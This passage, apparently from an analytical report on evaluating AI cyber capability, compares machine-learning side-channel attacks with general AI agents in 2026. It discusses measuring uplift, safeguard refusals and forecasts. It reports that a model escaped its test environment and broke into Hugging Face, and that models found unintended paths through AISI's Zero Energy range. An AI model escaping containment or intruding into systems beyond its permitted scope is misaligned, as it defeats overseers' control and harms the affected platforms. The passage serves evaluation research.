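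Labour and reach are difficult to measure, however, and this is the main argument for staying with efficiency. A count of traces is exact, and anyone can repeat it. Rodriguez and colleagues concede that estimates of an attack's cost are subjective and depend on context, so they combined records of real intrusions with experts' opinions. The RAND trial measured time saved and found that novices who completed a challenge did so 2.2 times as fast with AI, and technically trained people 1.4 times as fast, but neither figure was statistically significant. An evaluator who reports such numbers may only be presenting a guess as a measurement.

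A rough measure of something important can be more useful than an exact measure of something unimportant. Trials can record the hours worked, the share of novices who succeed and the price of each run, and adding participants makes all three figures less uncertain. The RAND figures were uncertain mainly because few people finished the challenges. ENISA's points for expertise, described earlier, are cruder, but certification laboratories use them every day.

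Another measure of reach is how soon a capability becomes available to everyone. According to AISI, the gap between the best closed models and those with downloadable weights was 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, and has since narrowed to 4 to 7 months. Safeguards also affect reach. Half of the RAND participants with AI met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to ask again three or more times. Tests run with safeguards off, such as Zero Energy, measure what a model can do, so the number of people who can get it to do so has to be measured separately.

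### Where the comparison with side channels breaks down

The lessons about baselines and search apply to any tool because they concern how to test attacks. The size of the gains doesn't carry over, because the information in a trace limits what any side-channel attack can achieve, whether it uses templates, a neural network or an AI agent. When a classical attack is already close to that limit, a better method can improve on it only slightly.

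Nobody knows of such a ceiling for attacks on software and networks. A program without flaws would resist every attacker, but nobody can count the flaws in a large program or calculate the effort needed to find the next one. Zero Energy's designers, for example, followed good defensive practice and deliberately left no way in, but AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the models found unintended paths. Evaluators can compare a model with the best known attack, but they can't tell how close that attack is to the best possible one.

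The networks in the side-channel papers only turn traces into probabilities, while people choose the target, record and label the traces, design the network and work out the key. Comparing a network with a template attack is fair because both perform the same step in this process.

A general agent can choose its own method instead of replacing one step of a fixed attack. It can write a template attack, download a published one, train a network, or look for an unprotected step that makes the statistical analysis unnecessary. On Zero Energy, the models formed hypotheses, tested them, and built or repaired their own tools, which Constantin reports AISI had not seen in its earlier ranges. Asking whether such an agent beats the classical method makes little sense, because the classical method is one of its tools. The useful comparison is between the same person with and without the agent, over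 the whole attack.

A full side-channel attack includes the months that specialists spend locating a leak in an unfamiliar chip. General agents might save much of that time, but published tests don't measure whether they do. Rodriguez and colleagues include side-channel attacks in their list of techniques but group their results by broader skills, such as reconnaissance and exploitation. Recording traces also takes equipment and physical access, which an agent on a computer doesn't have.

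### Whether the side-channel record would have predicted 2026

A forecaster in early 2025 who knew only the record of machine learning in side-channel analysis and cryptanalysis could reasonably have predicted that AI would make known attacks more efficient and that specialists would keep up. Neural networks had halved the number of traces needed on well-aligned masked targets and cut it by more on shifted ones, but experts who knew the masks had matched the networks. On Speck, classical cryptanalysts had regained the lead in computing time within three years.

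The forecast would have been far too low for general AI systems. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) reports that in July 2026 a model escaped its test environment, used previously unknown flaws and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Booz Allen sells cyber services, so it has an interest in describing the threat as large, but the intrusion is not in dispute. By December, models had solved Zero Energy in every completed run, and Anthropic and OpenAI had found cryptographic weaknesses that they would not describe.

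The main reason is that the forecaster would have been looking at a different part of the work. Better classifiers improved the statistical step, which was already efficient. The events of 2026 came from systems that took over steps people used to do, such as reading code, guessing where a flaw might be and trying again after a failure. The side-channel record did contain a clue, because researchers spent a long time on those steps before any statistical tool became useful. This showed where a more general system could help, but not when one would arrive.

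Forecasts based on direct tests of general AI also underestimated progress. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, the time horizon would take about 23 months to grow from Claude Sonnet 4.5's 16 minutes to eight hours. Sonnet 4.5 came out in September 2025, and by the following spring Mythos Preview was completing the suite's eight-hour tasks without a failure. The calculation is rough, because Sonnet 4.5 may have been below the trend and the suite has only six tasks of that length. AISI reported that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded its trend, but it couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or a new, faster rate.

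Conversely, the success of general agents against networks doesn't imply that they will recover keys from well-masked chips with fewer measurements, because the ceiling applies to them too. An agent that can't get enough traces has to find another way in, such as a step the designers forgot to mask. Gohr, Jacob and Schindler found such a step by hand with the CHES contest traces. The agents of 2026 have improved most at work like searching for these steps.
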